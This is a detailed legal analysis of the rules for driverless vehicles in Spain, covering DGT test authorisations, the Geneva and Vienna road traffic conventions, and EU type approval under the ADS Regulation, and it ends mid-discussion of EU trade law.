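# Driverless vehicles on public roads in Spain: what Spanish and EU law allows and what it lacks

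## Automated driving terms and which authority regulates what

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software do all the driving, so nobody needs to sit at the wheel. In Spain such a vehicle may use public roads if its operator holds a test authorisation from the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), the traffic authority within the Interior Ministry. Spain still lacks implementing rules for ordinary use, such as a company running a permanent service or a family owning the car. In 2021 Parliament empowered the Government to write these rules, and the Government has a draft but has not approved it.

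As of late November 2026, Spain had still not amended the Circulation Regulation, the royal decree that contains the rules of the road, to let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially. Fuentes (2026), in *El coche autónomo pide paso en España*, reported on 24 November that Anfac, the association of car and lorry manufacturers in Spain, was asking the authorities to speed up that amendment. Official sources confirm that the amendment is missing, although a trade association has its own reasons for calling regulation the bottleneck. The DGT's *Normativa en elaboración*, an undated list of rules in preparation, includes the decree on automated driving. The Government amended the Circulation Regulation twice in June 2026, through *Real Decreto 450/2026, de 3 de junio*, on intelligent transport systems, and *Real Decreto 518/2026, de 24 de junio*, on vulnerable road users, but neither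 is the decree that the manufacturers want.

### Levels of automation

Engineers and journalists usually classify automated cars by the levels set by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At level 2, the car controls both its steering and speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 system also handles its own failures within its conditions, so it doesn't need a driver ready to take over. A level 5 system would do the same on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage.

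ESdiario's *El coche autónomo ya está preparado para circular, queda despejar el camino* (2026) reports that 79% of the models on sale in Spain offer level 2 technology and 11% reach level 3. It describes the level 2 systems as autonomous driving, which overstates what they do. Under the UN regulation on driver assistance published for the EU in the Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea (2025), drivers always remain responsible for controlling the vehicle and must permanently monitor it and its surroundings. A level 2 car is legally an ordinary car with driver assistance, and even a level 3 car needs a licensed person in the driving seat.

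The DGT's *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025), the basis of Spain's testing programme for automated vehicles, does not include the SAE levels in its list of definitions. Its key term is *fully automated vehicle*, which means a vehicle that has an automated driving system and a certificate to move on its own, without human supervision, within a predefined operating environment. Levels 4 and 5 fit this definition, but level 3 does not, because it requires a person to be ready to take over.

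### One robotaxi in one district

A hypothetical robotaxi built for a single district of Madrid helps explain the remaining terms. It runs only on streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, between six in the morning and midnight, and never in heavy rain.

The *automated driving system* (ADS) is the car's hardware and software taken together, provided that they can perform the whole driving task continuously. That task, the *dynamic driving task*, has six parts in the DGT's definition:

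- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings and recognising what is there
- responding to it
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

Choosing the destination and the points along the route is not part of the driving task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving, and neither is a dispatcher who sends an empty car to a busier area.

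The district, the speed limit, the hours and the ban on heavy rain make up the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which the company designed this ADS. Article 11 bis of the Traffic Act, officially *Real Decreto Legislativo 6/2015, de 30 de octubre* (2015), already requires the system holder (the person or company answerable for the ADS) to notify the Vehicle Register of the system's capabilities and its ODD when registering the vehicle and after every update. If new software let our robotaxi operate in heavy rain, the company would have to report the change.

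If a cloudburst hits at five in the afternoon, the car is outside its ODD even though it hasn't moved. A level 3 car would alert its driver to take over, but the robotaxi has no driver, so the ADS must stop the vehicle safely by itself. The DGT calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the stable, stopped state at the end is the *minimal risk condition*.

The DGT distinguishes the roles people can still have in automated driving by what each person does and from where. An *on-board safety operator* sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car, and takes control in an emergency or when the system asks. A company would normally begin its tests with one. A *remote operator* sits in a control room. If a delivery van blocks the street and the robotaxi stops behind it, the remote operator looks through the cameras and approves a path around the van, and the ADS does the steering. A *remote driver*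 drives the vehicle continuously from outside it. If an employee at a console with a wheel and pedals steered the robotaxi from the depot to its district each morning, the car would have a driver on those trips. According to the law firm WFW, applicants for a test permit must distinguish these roles in their paperwork and give details of each person's licence and training.

The definitions do not fit together perfectly. A remote operator may perform the tasks of the on-board operator, which include taking control in an emergency, but the DGT also rules that the remote operator "shall not drive". These rules are compatible only if taking control remotely means giving commands such as "stop" or "pass on the left". An employee who used a joystick for thirty seconds to steer around a van would be hard to classify, because a remote operator may not drive and the DGT defines a remote driver's driving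 as "continuous and permanent".

### Selling the vehicle and using it

If the manufacturer of the robotaxi obtains an EU type-approval certificate under the rules for driverless vehicles, it may place the model on the market in Spain and every other member state. The certificate does not give it the right to operate the car in traffic.

In the preamble to its draft royal decree on automated driving, whose 2024 version still has the placeholder title *Real Decreto XXX/YYY, de XX de YY*, the Spanish Government distinguishes rules on putting a product into service from rules on using it. It argues that the two have separate fields and that the second kind presupposes the first, since nobody can use a vehicle that never lawfully reached the market. It cites judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice upheld the right of member states to restrict the use of certain vehicles to protect road safety,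 health or the environment. It also cites article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since July 2022, under which an automated driving system (ADS) satisfies the requirement of a driver if it complies with both the technical rules for vehicles and the domestic legislation that governs operation.

This part of the preamble is hard to dispute, even though a preamble argues for the text that follows it. When the European Commission adopted the technical rules for driverless vehicles in 2022, it left member states to regulate their use on public roads. A Spanish robotaxi company could therefore own a fleet of vehicles that are legal as products but be unable to use them on public roads except for tests.

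Permission to operate on public roads does not settle who is responsible for a crash or a traffic offence. In early November, doubts remained about accidents, insurance and liability even for the Madrid trials, which have human supervision, as Hombrados (2026) reported in *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad*.

"Circulating" has a wide meaning here because Article 2 of the Traffic Act covers public roads and public land suitable for traffic, in town and outside it. It also covers land that is unsuitable for traffic but in common use and, where no other rules apply, private roads and land that an indeterminate group of people uses. A privately owned supermarket car park open to any customer would normally fall within the Act, while a gated factory yard used only by staff and known suppliers would normally fall outside it. So a company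 can run a driverless shuttle inside a closed plant without any of the permissions discussed here.

### Who regulates what

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe is responsible for the international rules. One of its forums, WP.29, writes technical regulations for vehicles, and another, WP.1, oversees the road traffic conventions of Geneva (1949) and Vienna (1968). The EU harmonises the technical requirements that a vehicle must meet for approval, so a member state cannot set its own test for whether a driverless car is fit for sale.

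Within Spain, the Traffic Act assigns the regulation of automated vehicles to the central State (article 4(k)) and divides the work between two ministries (article 5(u)). The Interior Ministry makes the traffic and safety rules that vehicles with an ADS must obey on the road. The ministry responsible for industry develops the technical requirements for approval, which now means applying the EU's rules and writing the national rules that supplement them. The Interior Ministry also registers vehicles and issues their ordinary and temporary circulation permits through the Jefatura Central de Tráfico, an autonomous body that the DGT runs.

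The ministries' responsibilities are less clearly separated in the Vehicle Regulation, the royal decree on registration, permits and technical conditions. The ministers of the Interior and of Industry jointly proposed amending it to create a register of light personal vehicles, according to the DGT's impact report (2025). Any reform that affects both a vehicle's registration or permits and its technical conditions is likely to need both ministries to agree.

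Catalonia, the Basque Country and Navarre have taken over traffic policing and some related administration, though the rules of the road remain national. Every region also regulates passenger transport within its own territory. A robotaxi approved by the DGT would still need a transport licence to charge fares, and the name of the Spanish private-hire licence specifies that vehicles are hired out "with driver". Article 84 of *Ley 9/2025, de 3 de diciembre, de Movilidad Sostenible* (2025) requires the authorities in charge of transport licences to adapt their requirements to automated vehicles "where appropriate". The law has been in force since 5 December 2025, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's note on it (2025). Article 84 sets no deadline, and an authority that saw no need to adapt its requirements could probably defend leaving them unchanged. The same law creates a single office,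 under the DGT, where companies can apply for all the permits that a road test requires.

Municipalities regulate and police traffic on their own streets. They set parking rules, close streets when necessary, keep certain vehicles out for environmental reasons, and fine most offences committed there. A city council can therefore make a robotaxi service easier or harder to run, for example by deciding where the vehicles may stop for passengers. But the council cannot allow a type of vehicle on the road if national law does not.

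### The rank of Spanish norms

Spanish legal rules are ranked, and a lower-ranking rule cannot contradict a higher-ranking one. Much of the argument about driverless vehicles is about what rank of rule a given change requires.

Statutes rank below the Constitution. The Traffic Act has the force of a statute, although it is titled a "royal legislative decree". The Government compiled it from earlier laws under a delegation from Parliament. Changing it generally takes another statute, such as Law 18/2021, which added the provisions on automated vehicles.

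Royal decrees rank below statutes and fill in the detail that statutes leave open. The Council of Ministers approves them. The Circulation Regulation and the Vehicle Regulation both have this rank, so the Government can amend them without a vote in Parliament, but a minister acting alone cannot change their articles.

A ministerial order ranks below a royal decree but can update the decree's technical annexes if the decree permits it. *Orden PJC/528/2026, de 26 de mayo* (2026) updated three annexes of the Vehicle Regulation in this way, along with parts of two decrees on type approval.

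DGT instructions have the lowest legal rank. The director-general signs them, using powers already granted by a higher rule. The first Spanish regime for testing automated vehicles, the DGT's *Instrucción 15/V-113* (2015), was based on article 47 of the Vehicle Regulation, which allowed the DGT to grant special authorisations for research trials. The DGT invoked article 5(u) of the Traffic Act and the test provisions in article 44 of the Vehicle Regulation for the 2025 regime. Their low rank makes instructions quicker to issue, and the DGT introduced regimes in 2015, 2022 and 2025 without going to the Council of Ministers.

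But an instruction must comply with higher-ranking rules. When Parliament amended the Traffic Act in 2021, it empowered "the Government", meaning the Council of Ministers, to regulate how a vehicle with an ADS is certified as complying with the rules of the road, and which capabilities and ODDs appear in the Vehicle Register and on the circulation permit. The DGT therefore cannot set those rules by instruction.

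The Traffic Act limits what a royal decree can do, because Article 13 of that statute obliges the driver to be in a position to control the vehicle at all times. The Government can specify by decree how this duty applies when an ADS is active. It is much less clear whether it can also decide by decree that the ADS is the driver, as it proposes to do for parts of the Circulation Regulation.

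## The UN road traffic conventions and the requirement of a driver

Under article 31 of the Spanish law on treaties (Ley 25/2014), a treaty that Spain has joined and published prevails over every domestic rule except the Constitution. So if a treaty requires cars to have drivers, neither a royal decree nor an Act of Parliament can allow driverless cars without legal risk.

Two UN treaties, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, require vehicles to have a driver. Only the Geneva Convention binds Spain, and it has no exception for automated driving. The Vienna Convention has had one since 2022, but Spain never ratified that treaty.

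### The driver rule in both treaties

Article 8 of the Geneva Convention requires every vehicle, or combination of vehicles travelling as a unit, to have a driver. It also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and Article 10 requires them to keep their speed under control. The authentic English text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1958), defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road, or who is "in actual physical control" of them.

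Article 8 of the Vienna Convention, which is almost the same as Geneva's rule, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances and to be ready for any manoeuvre the situation demands. The consolidated text on Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's legal database, defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. This definition is shorter than Geneva's and does not mention physical control.

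In 2013 OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, proposed new wording for the Vienna Convention because people had begun to ask whether driver assistance was compatible with the duty of control, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records. Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment in 2014, according to the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (2016). It added Article 8(5 bis), under which a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the convention if it meets the UN's technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. This settled the question for lane keeping and similar functions, but a car using them still needed a driver.

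### Spain's position in the UN Treaty Collection

Spain acceded to the Geneva convention, the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949), on 13 February 1958, according to the UN Treaty Collection, the official register. Spain's official gazette, the BOE (1958), published the full text in Spanish on 12 April that year, so the treaty has been part of Spanish law for almost seventy years.

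The page for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (Vienna, 1968) shows that Spain signed the treaty on 8 November 1968, the day it was concluded. As of April 2026, the page showed no Spanish ratification. A state signals its intention to join a treaty by signing it, but takes on the treaty's rules only when it ratifies. The page also lists a Spanish reservation, which could be mistaken for evidence that Spain is a party. The convention has 91 parties, including every EU member state except Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Spain.

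### The two conditions in Article 34 bis

Eight governments, including those of France and Portugal, drafted the exception for automated driving. Their text, UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), came with an explanatory memorandum, and the amendment took effect on 14 July 2022. Under Article 34 bis, a moving vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an ADS that complies with:

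- domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their parts, and
- domestic legislation governing operation.

The Vienna Convention's technical and operating conditions must both be met. If Spain had ratified the convention, a robotaxi built for one district of Madrid would meet the technical condition with an EU type-approval certificate. It would still need to comply with Spanish rules on operating without a driver, which the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles leaves to the member states (recital 7).

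The robotaxi company would find it hard to argue that, where a country has no rules on operation, any system complies because there is nothing to breach. The last sentence of the article limits its effect to the territory where the relevant technical regulations and operating legislation "apply", which presupposes that they exist. The memorandum also describes compliance with both sets of rules as an additional safeguard, and it would be strange if a country could satisfy that safeguard by doing nothing.

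The Vienna Convention defines domestic legislation as the whole body of national or local laws and regulations in force. This definition is broad enough that it might cover Spain's test regime, at least for vehicles with a test authorisation. A draft decree does not qualify, because it is not in force.

The exception also applies only while the ADS is in use, so if the system shuts down and someone has to move the robotaxi out of a junction, that person must be a driver in the ordinary sense. According to the memorandum, no state has to accept automated vehicles merely because another state allows them. A driverless lorry that is legal in France therefore has no right under Article 34 bis to enter Spain.

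Article 34 bis also does not turn the ADS into a driver. The treaty still defines a driver as a person, and the amendment only treats the requirement to have one as met. It does not specify who owes the duties the convention places on drivers, such as the duty of control in Article 13. The memorandum states that the approach "respects the Convention's substantive requirements", which suggests that the vehicle must still behave as a well-driven one would. Domestic law has to establish who is responsible if it does not.

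### Why the exception does not reach Spain

The preamble to Spain's draft royal decree on automated driving relies on Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention, but that article provides no legal basis for driverless traffic in Spain. It relaxes the driver requirement only in the Vienna Convention, which does not bind Spain, so Spain must still meet the driver requirement in the Geneva Convention.

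The Geneva Convention has no equivalent. The UN page on that treaty lists proposals from November 2015 and March 2016 to amend Article 8, made while the parties to the Vienna Convention were adapting that treaty's Article 8 to driver assistance. As of August 2026, the page recorded no acceptance of either proposal. Earlier amendments, proposed by Austria in 1962 and France in 1964, never took effect because they did not meet the conditions in the treaty's amendment clause. The Geneva Convention is difficult to change because it has 103 parties, many of which have no driverless vehicles and little reason to reply to a circular about them.

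Spain could ratify the Vienna Convention, which includes Article 34 bis. The Vienna Convention would then replace the Geneva Convention in Spain's relations with states that belong to both, among them France, Italy and Portugal. Spain would still be bound by the Geneva Convention in its relations with states that belong only to that treaty, such as Ireland, Japan and the United States. Ratification would therefore help, but the meaning of "driver" in the Geneva text would still have to be settled.

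### Who can be a driver under the Geneva Convention

On the strictest reading, a driver is a human being inside the vehicle. Article 4 gives this some support. It includes the weight of the driver, and of any other persons carried, in a vehicle's laden weight, so the drafters plainly pictured someone on board. The Spanish translation in the BOE also supports this reading, because it says a vehicle "deberá llevar un conductor", where *llevar* can mean either "have" or "carry". But the authentic texts use the neutral "have" and *avoir*, and the definition of a driver also covers a person guiding a flock along a road, who is not in a vehicle. The rule on laden weight is about how officials weigh a vehicle, and the drafters probably never meant it to settle where the driver must be.

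If location doesn't matter, a remote driver qualifies, because an employee who steers the robotaxi from a console is driving it in the everyday sense of the word. However, the English phrase "actual physical control" might require hands on the vehicle's own controls. The French text has *maîtrise effective* (effective mastery) and the Spanish text in the BOE has *control efectivo*, neither of which includes the word "physical". The English and French texts are equally authentic, so an interpreter should look for a meaning that fits both, and real control over the vehicle's movements does.

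The remote operator is a harder case, since under the DGT's rules this person assists the ADS and "shall not drive". Spain would have to argue that someone who can order the car to stop is in control of it even though the software steers. Article 8(5) supports this argument because it requires drivers to be *able* to control their vehicles, not to control them continuously, but they must have this ability "at all times". An operator watching one car over a reliable connection might meet that requirement, but one responsible for ten cars could hardly do so if three needed help at once.

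The most permissive reading treats the ADS itself as the driver, or the company behind it, since "person" in legal English often includes companies. Much of the treaty resists this. Annex 8 sets a minimum age of eighteen for driving a motor vehicle in international traffic, a condition that makes sense only for human beings. Article 8 also contains its own exceptions. It lets domestic regulations fix the number of drivers in a convoy, and it lets cattle go unaccompanied in specially marked areas. Drafters who wrote exceptions for convoys and cattle could have let each state decide about single vehicles too, and they did not. (A state might use the convoy rule for lorries that follow a lead vehicle electronically, though that is no help to a taxi travelling alone.)

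The history of Article 34 bis supports two readings. If "driver" had always included software, the Vienna parties would not have needed an amendment to let software replace the driver, which suggests that the term did not include it. But the eight governments described their aim as greater legal certainty, which is also consistent with confirming a reading that was already arguable. The first inference seems only somewhat stronger to me, because states often legislate to remove doubt.

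State practice is the best argument for a lenient reading. The United States and Japan are parties to the Geneva Convention but not the Vienna Convention, and both have allowed vehicles with nobody at the wheel onto public roads. Under the general law of treaties, the parties' practice can affect a treaty's interpretation if it reflects their common agreement. Practice by a handful of the 103 parties does not establish such agreement, although it makes a complaint against Spain by one of those few states unlikely. On the text alone, a decree that gave each vehicle a remote human who could actually control it would be easier to defend than one that named the ADS as the driver.

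### Whether the rule covers purely local traffic

Spain could also argue that the Geneva Convention does not govern a taxi that never leaves Madrid. In Article 1, each state reserves jurisdiction over the use of its own roads and agrees to open them to international traffic, which Article 4 defines as traffic that crosses at least one frontier. The treaty's purpose, according to its preamble, is to promote the development and safety of international road traffic.

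The chapter containing the driver rule applies to more than foreign cars. Article 8 covers "every vehicle", and Article 6 obliges each state to ensure that people observe the chapter's rules. Article 9 requires all traffic moving in the same direction to keep to the same side, uniformly within each country. This rule would be useless if it applied only to foreign cars, so at least part of the chapter must cover local traffic, and nothing in Article 8 suggests that it should be read differently.

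Another state could bring a challenge, since Article 33 allows the parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but a challenge in a Spanish court is more likely. A taxi association, for instance, could ask the court to annul a royal decree on driverless vehicles on the ground that it conflicts with a higher-ranking treaty. The Government could reply that Article 6 requires states to take "appropriate measures", which lets them choose how to apply the rules. Without a ruling, a company investing in a Spanish fleet would have to treat the possible conflict as a legal risk, though probably a smaller one than the lack of domestic rules.

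### WP.1's work on a new treaty

WP.1, the UN forum that oversees both conventions, has tried to address them together. In March 2017 it discussed a draft common understanding of how they apply to automated driving functions, according to NRSO's *UNECE* (2017). In September 2018 it followed with a resolution on deploying highly and fully automated vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as an annex to the session report. Such a resolution only makes recommendations to states, so it may support a broad reading of "driver" but cannot amend the Geneva Convention.

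WP.1 then set up a group of experts to work on a separate legal instrument. Under the programme of work in UNECE (2022), the group was to first identify the road safety problems that such an instrument could address. Its findings could then help analyse how to complement the 1949 and 1968 conventions. This is more promising for Spain than Article 34 bis, because the programme also covers the 1949 Geneva Convention.

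Progress has been slow. The programme set a deadline of May 2022 for the initial assessment, but the experts were scheduled to meet again on 9 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025). The Austrian Parliament's *Position to be taken on behalf of the European Union* (2026) records that EU officials also prepared a common position for WP.1's session of 23 to 27 March 2026.

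The experts' project is separate from the UN technical regulation on driverless systems, which concerns the approval of vehicles and does not change the Geneva driver rule. *UNECE adopts first global regulatory framework for fully driverless AD systems* (Awan, 2026) reported on that regulation in June. A new treaty would bind Spain only if Spain joined it and enough other states joined for it to enter into force. The Geneva Convention took two and a half years to enter into force, and the Vienna Convention took eight and a half.

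## EU type approval of driverless vehicles

EU law governs whether a manufacturer may sell a driverless vehicle in Spain. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the Approval Regulation, sets the framework for approving cars, vans, lorries and buses. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on general vehicle safety, lists the extra systems that automated vehicles need, such as those that replace the driver's control. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the ADS Regulation, sets the detailed requirements for vehicles with no driver.

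The Approval Regulation defines a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a design speed above 25 km/h. A shuttle that cannot exceed 20 km/h therefore falls outside the regulation, even if it carries passengers on public streets.

### The three uses that qualify

A manufacturer can obtain approval for an ADS only if the vehicle has one of three uses. The first is carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, such as a robotaxi service in one district of Madrid. The second is travelling a predefined route with fixed start and end points, such as a lorry route between two warehouses. The third is parking itself. A car that could take its owner anywhere in Spain without a driver fits none of these uses, so its manufacturer cannot obtain approval for it under this regulation.

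A family could still own a *dual-mode vehicle*, which has a driver's seat and can switch between manual and fully automated driving. But it may switch modes only when stopped, so the owner couldn't let the system take over on a motorway and resume driving at the exit. A separate UN regulation covers Level 3 systems, which allow the switch while the vehicle is moving.

The ADS Regulation allows almost no remote driving, so its approval would be of little use to a company that planned to drive its robotaxis remotely. The remote operator may ask the ADS to stop safely, or to move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but may not drive the vehicle. Someone may also move the vehicle manually for maintenance or after such a stop, again at up to 6 km/h. Anyone doing this by remote control must be within ten metres of the vehicle and able to see it. If the manufacturer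 intends the vehicle to be driven manually at higher speeds, it counts as dual-mode and needs a driver's seat.

### The safety case and the audit of the company

The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, which need not be Spain. Each vehicle type can have only one EU approval.

The authority audits the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer must show that it has a *safety management system*, meaning procedures for designing, testing and releasing the ADS, monitoring it in service and correcting weaknesses that appear after registration. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. If it expires, or the authority withdraws it because of major failings, the vehicle may also lose its approval.

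The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/481 de la Comisión* (2026) extended this duty in March 2026. The manufacturer must now have arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS, including service providers. If a robotaxi maker hires a contractor to run its control room, it must make sure the contractor's safety procedures meet the standard.

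The manufacturer prepares a safety case for the vehicle, which the European Commission calls the safety concept. It describes the operational design domain (ODD), the sensors, the software architecture and the situations in which the car will ask a remote operator for help. In its hazard analysis, the manufacturer must trace possible accidents back to the design and possible faults forward to their consequences. The analysis must cover cyberattacks, passenger misuse, poor maintenance and a lost connection to the control room. The manufacturer may keep commercially sensitive analysis on its premises, where the authority may inspect it.

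The manufacturer must also declare that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is one death per ten million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis running 18 hours a day would accumulate almost ten million hours in a year, so its operator could meet the target and still expect about one death annually.

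No company could prove such a low rate by test driving alone. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night. Approval therefore has to rely on hazard analysis, simulation and selected tests.

Approval therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's own documents. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument but doesn't repeat the analysis. It may not substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on the competence of the simulation team, but it may check the simulation tools against physical tests.

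### Scenarios and tests

The manufacturer must consider nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (rare or dangerous situations) and failure scenarios (such as a broken sensor). The ADS Regulation supplies a minimum set, and the manufacturer derives the rest from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). For example, a robotaxi that drives only on city streets does not need a motorway toll station scenario.

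Some of the minimum scenarios come with numbers. If another vehicle cuts in front, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds a threshold. *Time to collision* is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The threshold in seconds is:

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, β is the maximum braking deceleration, ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system needs to start braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a car with belted passengers, β is 6 m/s² and τ is 0.3 seconds.

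Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a car moves into its lane at 20 km/h. The speed difference of 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, gives a time-to-collision threshold of 0.94 seconds, which is a gap of about eight metres. If the gap is larger, the robotaxi must not hit the car. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who could fall if it braked hard, the regulation assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 1.9 seconds. Below the threshold, the automated driving system may try to soften the crash instead of avoiding it, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The duty to avoid a collision applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

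At vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h, the automated driving system (ADS) must avoid hitting pedestrians who cross in plain view at up to 5 km/h and cyclists who do so at up to 15 km/h. If an obstacle such as a parked van hides the person, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. If a child ran out from behind a van, a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h could therefore hit the child at 30 km/h and meet this requirement, although the general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions would still apply.

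The ADS Regulation also has rules for choices between lives. If a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put passengers' lives above those of people outside the vehicle.

The authority can accept simulations as part of the evidence, but it must also carry out or witness physical tests. It chooses combinations of speed, road curvature and other parameters, which makes it harder for a company to tune its software to a known test. The tests on a track include:

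- keeping in lane for at least five minutes
- stopping for a pedestrian when a ball or shopping bag is also in view
- turning right across the path of a cyclist
- driving over a manhole cover without braking hard

The authority also induces faults to see whether the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. On real roads, it tests how the vehicle handles junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and police signals. These road tests must comply with local law, so in Spain the company needs a DGT test authorisation before its vehicle is approved.

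The vehicle must also obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A German authority approving a robotaxi for Madrid would therefore have to judge whether the software obeys Spanish rules. Under its draft royal decree, Spain would also certify this itself.

If the vehicle passes, the authority approves its automated driving system (ADS). The manufacturer must also meet the other requirements for whole-vehicle approval. Once it has that approval, the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, which the buyer needs to register the vehicle.

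### Reporting once the vehicles are in use

The European Commission requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in traffic. They must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any collision that happens while the ADS is engaged and leaves someone needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a certain threshold. Manufacturers have a month to report other serious problems that they need to fix, such as a vehicle operating outside its ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report every year whether the ADS performs as safely in service as it did in the assessment.

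These reports go to approval and market surveillance authorities, which in Spain do not include the DGT, the traffic authority. But the regulation lets each member state designate other authorities to receive vehicle data through the transport operator. Spain could designate the DGT, although access to crash data raises separate questions.

The approval rules also apply to changes made after launch. If the robotaxi company releases software that can handle heavy rain, it must inform both Spain's Vehicle Register and the authority that granted the approval. That authority decides whether to revise the approval, extend it after new tests or require a new one.

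### The limit of 1,500 registrations a year

Under ordinary type approval, a manufacturer may build any number of vehicles if they meet every act listed in Annex II of the Approval Regulation. Driverless vehicles have trouble meeting some of these acts, which were written on the assumption that a vehicle has a human driver. Since 2022 the EU has allowed exceptions for driverless vehicles under its small-series scheme, provided that no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type are registered in the Union per year.

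The European Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024. It missed that date and still describes the limit on series size as current in the preamble to Regulation 2026/481. It proposes to lift the limit for automated parking first, because UN rules on steering and braking now allow parking systems to comply with the ordinary approval framework.

Regulation 2026/481, which applies from 24 March 2026, sets the safety requirements for cars that park themselves. While parking itself, a car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The system may start and finish only at a parking space or a designated handover point. If the manufacturer does not allow occupants, the car must check that no person or animal is inside.

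The limit comes from the Approval Regulation and its annexes, but the articles of Regulation 2026/481 amend only the ADS Regulation. Lifting the limit, even for parking, therefore requires a further legal act. Approval of a parking system also does not settle whether the car may use it in a Spanish car park open to the public.

#### A manufacturer that wants 4,000 robotaxis a year

The small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of one vehicle type per calendar year across all member states combined. If German operators take 1,000 of these, Spanish operators can have at most 500. A manufacturer that wanted to register 4,000 robotaxis of one type every year would fall 2,500 vehicles further behind its plan each year.

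Approval of three types would allow 4,500 registrations, but the manufacturer would have to design three substantially different vehicles. The Approval Regulation defines a type by a set of basic features and includes variants and versions within it, so a new colour or trim level would not create a new type.

Manufacturers can also seek national small-series approval, which has separate annual limits for each country's market. This approval is valid only in the country that grants it, but other states must accept it unless they have reasonable grounds to think that its technical requirements are not equivalent to their own. A state that does not answer within two months is deemed to have accepted it. A manufacturer could add some vehicles this way, but would have to deal with many authorities.

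The best route to approval for 4,000 vehicles a year is probably Article 39, which allows exemptions for new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility and present test results that prove the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets those rules. Article 39 sets no fixed limit on numbers, but the Commission must authorise the approval and may impose a limit. While the Commission decides, the national authority can grant a provisional approval valid in its own country, which other states may accept. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. A company that built a factory for 4,000 vehicles a year on the basis of a provisional approval would be taking a considerable risk.

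For now, the 1,500-vehicle limit has little effect in Spain, because the lack of rules on using driverless vehicles keeps commercial fleets from getting close to that size.

### Whether Spain must let an approved vehicle circulate

Under Article 6(5) of the Approval Regulation, member states may not "prohibit, restrict or impede" the sale, registration or entry into service of vehicles that comply with it. The main exception is for vehicles that present a serious risk or turn out not to comply. To use this exception, Spain would have to evaluate the vehicle, require the manufacturer to correct the problem and notify the other states and the Commission, which can overrule unjustified measures. Spain could not use this procedure to object to driverless cars in general.

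A manufacturer could argue that the article also gives its robotaxis access to Spanish streets. EU law defines entry into service as a vehicle's first use in the Union "for its intended purpose", and a robotaxi's purpose is to carry passengers without a driver. If Spain registered the car and then banned it from every street, Spain would arguably be impeding the car's entry into service. The article also lets states refuse "circulation on the road" to vehicles that exceed EU limits on size and weight. This exception would be unnecessary if the general rule did not cover circulation.

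Spain has a stronger argument from the wording of the general rule, which does not mention circulation. Directive 2007/46/EC, which the Approval Regulation replaced, forbade states to restrict a vehicle's circulation on the road on grounds of its construction or functioning. The legislature left those words out in 2018, which suggests that it did not mean to guarantee circulation, though it could have thought "entry into service" covered it.

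Recital 7 of the ADS Regulation also supports Spain's position. It leaves rules on circulation and safe operation to the member states and states that they need not predefine areas or routes. The recital is not conclusive, because it is subject to the Approval Regulation, and the Commission could not take away a right that Parliament and the Council had granted. But it is consistent with the rest of the system, since an ADS must obey national traffic rules and member states must therefore have the power to make them.

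#### The Court of Justice on rules of use

Even if Article 6(5) does not guarantee circulation, the EU treaties prohibit Spain from unjustifiably restricting trade in goods between member states. The Court of Justice has applied this prohibition to rules on how people may use a product.

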